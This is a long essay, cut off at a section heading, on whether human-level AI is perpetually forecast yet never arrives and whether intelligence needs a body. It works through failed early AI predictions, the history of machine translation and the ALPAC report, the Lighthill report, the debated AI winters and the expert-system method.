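# Is artificial intelligence always imminent and never here? Failed forecasts and the argument that intelligence needs a body

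## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count against it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Its founders proposed the field in 1955 and met at Dartmouth College the following summer to start work. Ever since, researchers and companies have been predicting human-level AI, which could do nearly all the mental work people can do. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. Critics have answered with two arguments, one about the failed predictions and one about computer programs' lack of a body.

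The track-record argument, at its strongest, is about how much a forecast is worth, not just the fact that human-level AI has not arrived. Forecasters in earlier decades saw an impressive program, assumed steady progress would follow and announced a date, but then progress stopped. If people now show the same confidence on the same kind of evidence, their confidence should not change anyone's mind much. The computer scientist Peter Kassan compared AI with flight in *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine. He wrote that fifty years after the Wright brothers, aircraft had fought in two world wars, carried paying passengers all over the world and broken the sound barrier, whereas fifty years of work on human-level AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a newer version of the complaint, that promoters present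 AGI as both imminent and inevitable in the long term, and such a promise is hard to prove wrong.

According to the embodiment argument, intelligence, or some part of it, requires a body that acts in the world and feels the results. People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and they build more abstract ideas on such experience. Their needs and emotions tell them what matters in a situation. A program that has only symbols can relate them to one another, but it is unclear what connects them to the things they stand for. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) draws on neuroscience, psychology and linguistics for this view, and doubts that anyone can separate human intelligence from emotion, desire and a sense of self. The best-known versions of the argument come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

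People often combine the argument from failed forecasts with the argument that intelligence needs a body. Mitchell does so openly, since she thinks forecasts of AI went wrong partly because researchers assumed that intelligence is all in the brain. But the two arguments are independent. Forecasts can fail even when the goal is reachable. Powered flight was achievable in 1902, though every attempt had failed. Mitchell also describes how neural networks (programs that learn from examples) disappointed their backers in the 1980s and 1990s. Around 2010, larger data sets, faster chips and better training methods let them solve many problems that had been out of reach, and they did so without bodies. Conversely, even if every prediction about chess and translation had come true on time, software might still be unable to achieve whatever part of intelligence needs a body.

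The two arguments can conflict. Kassan counts robotics as one of AI's three main branches and sees "a half-century of stagnation and disappointment" there too. If a bad record is a reason to give up on a line of research, it is also a reason to give up on machines with bodies, which supporters of embodiment think intelligence requires. A bad record can also support a much weaker conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record" and concludes only that nobody should be sure about dates.

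### The kinds of machine in dispute

Symbolic AI was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. A programmer writes down facts as symbols, together with explicit rules for manipulating them, such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suggest that drug". An expert system is a symbolic program whose rules come from interviews with human specialists. Mitchell describes such systems as brittle, because the specialists relied on common sense without noticing it and so left it out of the rules. Symbolic AI rested on a hypothesis that directly contradicts the embodiment argument. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the approach, proposed that a system of this type has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

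A neural network consists of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write its rules. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and do tasks. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs. People call an LLM an agent when it can use tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, to work through a task over many steps.

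A robot has sensors and moving parts, and any of these kinds of program can control it. The programs alone are disembodied AI, meaning software that takes in and gives out symbols, text or images. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction and counts language models and image recognisers as disembodied.

The line between embodied and disembodied AI is hard to draw. Every computer is a physical object in a particular place, so in a minimal sense all AI already has a body. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) make this point in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, their report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, but they regard whether the body plays a substantive role in the intelligence as the deeper question. Connecting an LLM to a robot may not be enough either. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) rejects that as a definition and requires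 a closed loop, in which perception guides action and the results of action feed back into perception and thought. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, go further and require an embodied system to continually negotiate the function, design and integrity of its own body, as living things do. By that standard an ordinary robot is not embodied, and its successes and failures are weak evidence for or against the claim that intelligence needs a body.

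### Turing's two routes

The split between the two kinds of machine is older than the field's name. Alan Turing (1948), in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that first appeared in print in 1968, considered two ways to make a machine think. He could take a whole man and replace every part with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", with a computer of immense size controlling the assembly from a distance. Turing thought this probably the "sure" way, though he noted that the creature would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. He rejected it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what he could do with a "brain" more or less without a body, and he listed five fields to try:

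- games, such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- the learning of languages
- translation between languages
- cryptography
- mathematics

In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks observes that games, translation and mathematics went on to form a large part of AI research in its first decade. Turing left the body out because of the state of engineering in the 1940s, not because he had a theory that bodies were irrelevant. Brooks also points to what Turing called cultural search, the idea that people learn largely from those around them. That makes society a second candidate, alongside the body, for what software lacks.

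Turing thought that building the whole man was probably the sure route to a thinking machine, which leaves open the possibility of other routes. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who took up Brooks's essay in 2026, is similarly careful, writing that intelligence based on symbols and text alone "may remain fundamentally incomplete". Many people who invoke the embodiment argument make a much stronger claim.

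### Five claims about bodies

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least five things, and evidence against one of them may leave the rest untouched.

The boldest claim is that any intelligence at all needs a body. The fact that every creature uncontroversially called intelligent has one is only weak evidence for this. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that scaling up present systems cannot by itself produce AGI, but admits that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi therefore tries to keep only those requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence does not need a body. In their view, symbols need grounding, a consistent link to something outside the symbols, and a digital environment can supply it.

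Ma and Narayanan also describe a machine that would support their case, an LLM that runs on a server, stores its memory in files and writes its own tools. A person gives it a goal, such as earning a certain sum in a fixed time. It looks for work to sell online, compares what each method earns and does more of what pays. The person will carry out its instructions but contributes no ideas. An agent that did this reliably, across many unfamiliar goals, would count against the claim that all intelligence needs a body. A critic could object that the agent relies on its helper's body, so goals it can reach wholly online are a cleaner test.

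A more common claim is that *humanlike* intelligence needs a body. New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* quotes the bioengineer Giulio Sandini, who holds that a machine with such intelligence must be able "to acquire its own experiences". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but rejects the idea that intelligence in general depends on one kind of body. One researcher, whose views appear in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), argues that word meanings relate the human body and what it can do to the surroundings, so a system without such a body will have great difficulty understanding language as people do.

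A disembodied system would count against the claim if, on fresh tests, it judged sensory, practical and social situations as people do, down to making the same kinds of mistake. Some defenders would reply that the system still does not understand as people do. Their claim would then no longer be about what the system can do, so no test of ability could count against it.

Another question is when the body matters. At the Santa Fe workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed to patients who stay conscious and keep thinking while paralysed by certain drugs. Another participant added people with locked-in syndrome, who have written books by blinking. Lisa Miracchi, a philosopher who defends embodiment, replied that such exceptional cases do not show that the outside world is irrelevant to what thoughts are about. The cases do count against the idea that thinking requires constant movement,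 but they leave open whether anyone could come to think without ever having had a working body.

The claim about learning at human speed is that children may learn so much from so little because they move about, handle things and see what happens. A disembodied system that mastered an unfamiliar game or trade with about as much practice as a person needs would count against it. The comparison has to account for what each learner starts with, since an LLM has already read more than any person could, and a person has an inherited brain and a childhood of experience. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes, tries to do this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills given its prior knowledge and experience. Even if the claim is true, it may matter less than it seems, because a slow learner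 can still become capable if it can easily get enough practice.

The claim that physical skill requires a body is trivial on one reading, since tying a shoelace takes something like a hand. On the interesting reading, a system can acquire physical skill only by acting. Evidence against this would be software that had learned only from text and video and, when first connected to a robot, coped with an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person does. Practice in a simulator would be less clear evidence, because a simulated body is arguably a body. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. Clumsy robots do not refute the claim, because a robot can have a body and lack whatever else skill requires.

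Finally, some people hold that consciousness needs a body, which is a different claim from saying that intelligence does. Ma and Narayanan treat consciousness and emotion as features of human intelligence in particular, and think that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Even if a program passed every test above, whether it feels anything would remain an open question.

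### Three senses of arrival

The claim that "AI never arrives" is no more precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three events that people treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include it. Transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

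A new technology can take decades to change the economy. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but widespread use is not the same as economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Economic change also doesn't require general intelligence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) allows that a generally intelligent system could cost too much to run, and that a narrow drug-discovery program could have a huge economic effect.

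If "never" is a claim about capability, one well-checked system that performs nearly all the mental work people can do would refute it, whether or not anyone sells the system. If it is about deployment, the counterevidence would be ordinary organisations routinely giving that whole range of work to such a system. A popular chatbot that helps with some of the work would not be enough. If it is about transformation, the counterevidence would be large shifts in output or employment that economists can trace to AI.

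The test of capability also depends on whether the definition includes a body. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "Levels of AGI" scheme treats physical abilities as making a system more general but does not require them for generality. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a rival goal, "Physical AGI", which requires reliable action in the physical world. The same machine could meet one of these definitions and fall far short of another. If the definition requires a body, the embodiment argument becomes true by definition and does not explain why software fell short.

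Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

Dated forecasts that came true on time, or machines that reached a milestone well before experts expected, would count against the track-record argument. Anyone keeping count has to fix the milestones in advance because, as Hendrycks and colleagues complain, the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master tasks that once seemed to need human intellect. No number of missed dates can prove that AI will never arrive, because a single later success would refute that claim.

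## What did the founders of AI promise, and what came of it?

The proposal that gave AI its name set no date for human-level AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer.

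They also thought the computers of the day were nearly good enough. They conceded that the machines might lack the brain's speed and memory, but saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". As late as 1961, Marvin Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but he thought it possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer, as Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. John McCarthy, another proposer, said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

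### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, drew much more excited publicity in 1958 for the perceptron, an early neural network. Its light sensors fed a layer of "association" units through random connections, and those units fed one or more response units. When the machine gave a response, or the experimenter forced one, the active association units feeding that response gained strength. After seeing enough squares and circles, the machine would tend to respond one way to squares and another to circles. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units feeding each response would, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time.

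The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt the bolder claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence".

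His own article from that summer made grand claims but was more cautious than the headlines. He announced that a machine would soon be able to identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He thought perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and he hoped that later versions would translate speech and land aircraft. But he also wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that he expected no practical applications "in the immediate future", and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

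In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of the limits of simple networks of this kind, and funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Neural networks now read handwriting, follow spoken commands and translate speech. They are much larger than the perceptron and learn by different methods, so their success supports Rosenblatt's general approach more than the machine he built.

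### Simon's four predictions

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the following ten years. He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the talk, including Simon's warning that successful programs of the type he had in mind were "still very few". His examples included a program that found proofs in logic, one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and one that played checkers fairly well.

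The mathematician Richard Bellman called the talk's claims "magnificent" but "not scientific writing" in the journal that had published it, as Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. Simon and Newell stood by their dates, replying that they wanted society's intellectual leaders to pay attention to developments "that we judge to be only a decade off".

The deadline for all four predictions was November 1967. The middle column of the table relies mostly on *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's hostile but detailed review of the field for RAND.

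| Prediction for 1967 | What existed by late 1965 | When and how far it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is the world's chess champion | Programs that played legal but poor chess | In 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Programs that proved known theorems in logic and school geometry | By 2026 at the latest, when AI systems solved famous open problems |
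| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Counterpoint by the ILLIAC computer, which one "competent judge" had found interesting by 1957 | No clear date, because Simon did not say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or qualitative statements about programs | A problem-solving program whose steps partly matched those of a person | Not literally; programs are a common tool in psychology, but many theories are still verbal |

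Simon had little evidence for his chess prediction. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. The program that Newell and Simon wrote with their colleague J. C. Shaw used a full board, but in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus found no real improvement over the next five years. The computer that eventually beat the world champion benefited from four decades of growth in computing power.

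Early AI work in mathematics caused similar excitement. One reviewer said Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof, which "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that the first known announcement of the proof dated from about AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

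Simon was therefore wrong by decades about when computers would master chess and mathematics, but right that they could.

### Three famous quotations

Popular histories of AI tend to repeat the same few forecasts, and not all of them are equally reliable.

Simon's best-known line is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960, though writers often date it to 1965, so the deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon's examples were some kinds of problem solving, services that depend on meeting people face to face, and work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

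This context softens the forecast less than it might seem to. Comparative advantage depends on what else each worker could be doing. People can have a comparative advantage at driving bulldozers even if machines drive them better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. So Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. He also made the technical claim elsewhere in 1960. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes him as expecting machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

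Minsky's famous forecast is genuine. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. In 1961, when he was 33, he had been more careful, saying only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing it happen.

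The most extreme quotation is also the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years" and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up".

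There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser lists some of the article's errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him.

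Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is harder to check. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy saying something similar is from 1977. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The *Life* quotation isn't reliable evidence, but Minsky's own words from 1967 show that he was far too optimistic. Most AI researchers were growing warier of such forecasts by the time the mathematician James Lighthill delivered his critical report on British AI research in 1973.

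### Good's ranges and the cautious voices

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving error bars. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a good enough machine would design a better one and so start an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

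In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. These forecasts were for slightly different machines, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but all of them have passed. He stated his uncertainty, but his ranges were too narrow.

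Other prominent researchers expected slower progress. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". He said pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple job. Two years later he expected "remarkable advances" in rule-of-thumb programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

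J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, proposed in 1960 that people and computers should work as partners until computers could think alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He wrote that this would leave about 15 years for the partnership, but that the number "may be 10 or 500".

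John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel in 1961. McCarthy told Pierce that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

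The optimists' fame makes it hard to tell how typical they were. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists in or near the field, more respondents thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away than expected it within twenty. Muehlhauser thinks a careful outsider in the 1960s who spent more than forty hours studying the field would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, but he admits he can't be sure, since he already knew how things had turned out.

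### Machine translation from promise to product

Machine translation is the most complete case from this period. It had a dated promise, large public spending and an official inquiry, and it eventually worked.

In New York on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards. The computer translated each one in six or seven seconds, using a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules.

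One of the rules dealt with the Russian phrase "gyeneral mayor", which needs the opposite word order in English. The dictionary attached the code 21 to the first word and 110 to the second. When the program read a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order, giving "major general". Another pair of codes made it translate a Russian preposition as "of" after the word for "science", though elsewhere the same preposition could mean "about".

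The linguists had written the sentences themselves and tested the rules beforehand on officials in Washington who knew no Russian. Six rules were enough for every sentence in the demonstration. The demonstration showed that a computer could apply rules of grammar, but it was poor evidence that one could translate ordinary text, which isn't written to fit the rules.

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor who had started the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He thought scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as one hundred rules. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would now design a special translating machine. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that it should be ready in three to five years.

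Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and Kenny (1954) printed the warning in the *Christian Science Monitor*. Even so, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) concludes that this small experiment raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

The five years ran out in 1959. In 1964, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the government agencies paying for the research. Pierce, the sceptic from the 1961 panel, chaired it. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, defined machine translation as going from source text to useful translated text with no human translator or editor. By that definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific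 text, and none was "in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to use human editors. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already identified the mistake in a survey of the field that Dreyfus quotes. Researchers had solved many problems quickly at the start, and felt that a working system was "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems first, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed", so the number already solved was a poor guide to how much work was left.

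ALPAC printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. Two of the programs gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants because the Russian word can mean either. One program rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and another rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". A human translator would know from the subject that cages and fabrics made no sense. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier" and wrote that adequate translation would come only when a machine could "understand" what it was translating.

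Tests on readers confirmed that the output was bad, though not useless. People who read physics texts in raw machine translation worked 21% more slowly than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After human editing, comprehension was still 13% lower. ALPAC also found the sentences from 1954 more readable than the new samples, but noted that the earlier text had been simple or specially selected. The comparison mostly shows that the original demonstration made machine translation look better than it was.

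ALPAC put government spending on this research at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the Defense Department. The committee doubted that the country needed the result. About 500 translators looking for work were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The verdict was therefore partly economic, and the committee wrote that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need.

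The ALPAC report considered a sudden success in machine translation "very unlikely", but it never claimed that the task was impossible, and it favoured further research "in the name of science". Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the study of language with computers. Funding for translation itself largely ended. The National Science Foundation then ignored machine translation until 1985, according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*.

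It is less clear how much of this ALPAC caused. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsors had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. The committee's figures only partly fit that account. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but then rose to more than $2 million in 1964 before falling again.

By about 2012, as CIO reported, anyone could translate the 1954 sentences in about ten seconds with Google Translate on a phone. This was a weak test, since those sentences had always been the easy ones. General scientific text was harder, but neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text can now turn a Russian biology paper into useful English without a human editor, which meets ALPAC's definition. People still check translations when mistakes would be serious.

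Dostert's forecast was off by decades, and ALPAC correctly judged that success was not close. Yngve's forecast has held up best. He told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge it required.

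## Did AI really boom and collapse again and again?

Popular histories divide AI's past into springs and winters. In Mitchell's version, the optimism of the 1960s gave way to a first AI winter, when funding and belief in AI fell sharply. Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s with expert systems and large government programs, then collapsed again before the decade ended. Wikipedia dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. By this account, the present boom is the third, and people who make the track-record argument expect it to end like the others.

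Historians disagree on the dates, however. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts the start of the second winter around the mid-1980s, while *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) describes a spring that lasted until 1987. Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Half of that period falls within Wikipedia's first winter.

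### Lighthill's report on British AI

The first AI winter supposedly began with a British report. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh's researchers were pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists.

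It is unclear how independent Lighthill was. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, draws on Lighthill's private papers and makes the milder claim that the council gave him "a preliminary steer".

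Lighthill attacked only part of AI. He accepted the case for advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical. He also accepted computer models of the brain and of psychological processes. Both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He criticised the work that was supposed to connect automation with the study of the brain, which he called "building robots". The label covered actual robots, chess programs and programs that moved imaginary toy blocks, all of which imitated some human ability without doing a useful job.

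Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program searching for a plan has ten possible moves at each step, it faces a hundred sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten, so a faster computer gets it only slightly further. He found that programs escaped this problem only when programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about the task. He praised DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, for using such knowledge. General methods had disappointed him, and ordinary engineering was hard to beat. A British firm had already used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators were satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

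Lighthill also made an early version of the track-record argument. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these. He was right to doubt those dates but less reliable on particular tasks, such as machine recognition of handwriting, which he wrote "appears completely out of reach".

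John McCarthy replied that most AI researchers would immediately "lose intellectual contact" with Lighthill if anyone took his categories seriously. The categories had no respectable place for studying intelligence for its own sake, in brains or machines, which is what many of these researchers thought they were doing.

The Lighthill report damaged AI research in Britain. According to the introduction to an online edition of the report, the academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and according to a history Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for it at all but two universities. But Lighthill wrote in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because the university had moved Michie to the sidelines. He was hardly neutral, and a review of British AI that same autumn recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff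 and facilities.

### What happened to American money

American AI depended on the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which had funded a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review or any promise of specific results. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence over universities. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" military use. Haigh points to 1973 legislation that explicitly applied such a rule to ARPA, which then became DARPA, with a D for "Defense". Lighthill's report can't have been the main cause of the change in American funding, because Congress's motive had nothing to do with him.

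The National Research Council found that under the new rules, the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". But the agency demanded more interim reports and more tangible results, and some projects lost all their funding, including the robot work at the Stanford Research Institute.

Such a cut can be a poor measure of the technology, as it was in speech recognition. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, the results led to a dispute, and the agency dropped its planned second phase. It resumed large-scale funding in 1984. Two researchers who had worked on the first program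 founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

### The case that there was no first winter

Haigh accepts that elite laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s, but thinks they have had too much influence on how people in the field remember its history, because their researchers gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs. To see how everyone else was doing, he looked at the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

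Google's counts of phrases in English-language books and other texts support the same conclusion. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. In 1979 AI researchers founded their own national association.

These figures measure interest. A person could join the ACM's group without a research grant, and the members included people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Haigh calls his count a first step and suggests checking it against course enrolments, conference attendance and publications. Still, membership almost tripled in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

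Expectations of human-level AI did collapse as researchers grew warier. Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, recalled that when he first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 it was in "explosive growth", and general-purpose intelligence seemed close. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult". Confidence fell in the 1970s while the number of people in the field rose, and funding varied by country and laboratory.

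### How to build an expert system

The boom of the 1980s grew out of the lesson Lighthill had drawn from DENDRAL, that programs succeed when they contain detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, turned this lesson into a general method at Stanford. His group's next well-known program was MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. Defense Media Network reports that MYCIN used about 600 rules and was right in 69% of test cases.

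The group then removed the medical rules and kept the part of MYCIN that did the reasoning. Anyone could now load this "shell" with rules about another subject. Haigh's later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes the work that followed:

1. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a human expert about how he or she made decisions.
2. The engineer turned the answers into candidate rules and loaded them into the shell.
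3. The engineer ran the program on test cases whose right answers were already known.
4. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it, went back to the expert and changed the rules.

Feigenbaum argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. People could read the rules and check each step of the reasoning, an advantage that neural networks still lack. The method's weakness was that it relied on interviews with experts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that experts often could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and that turning what they did say into formal rules was slow and expensive.

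### XCON and its 59 maintainers

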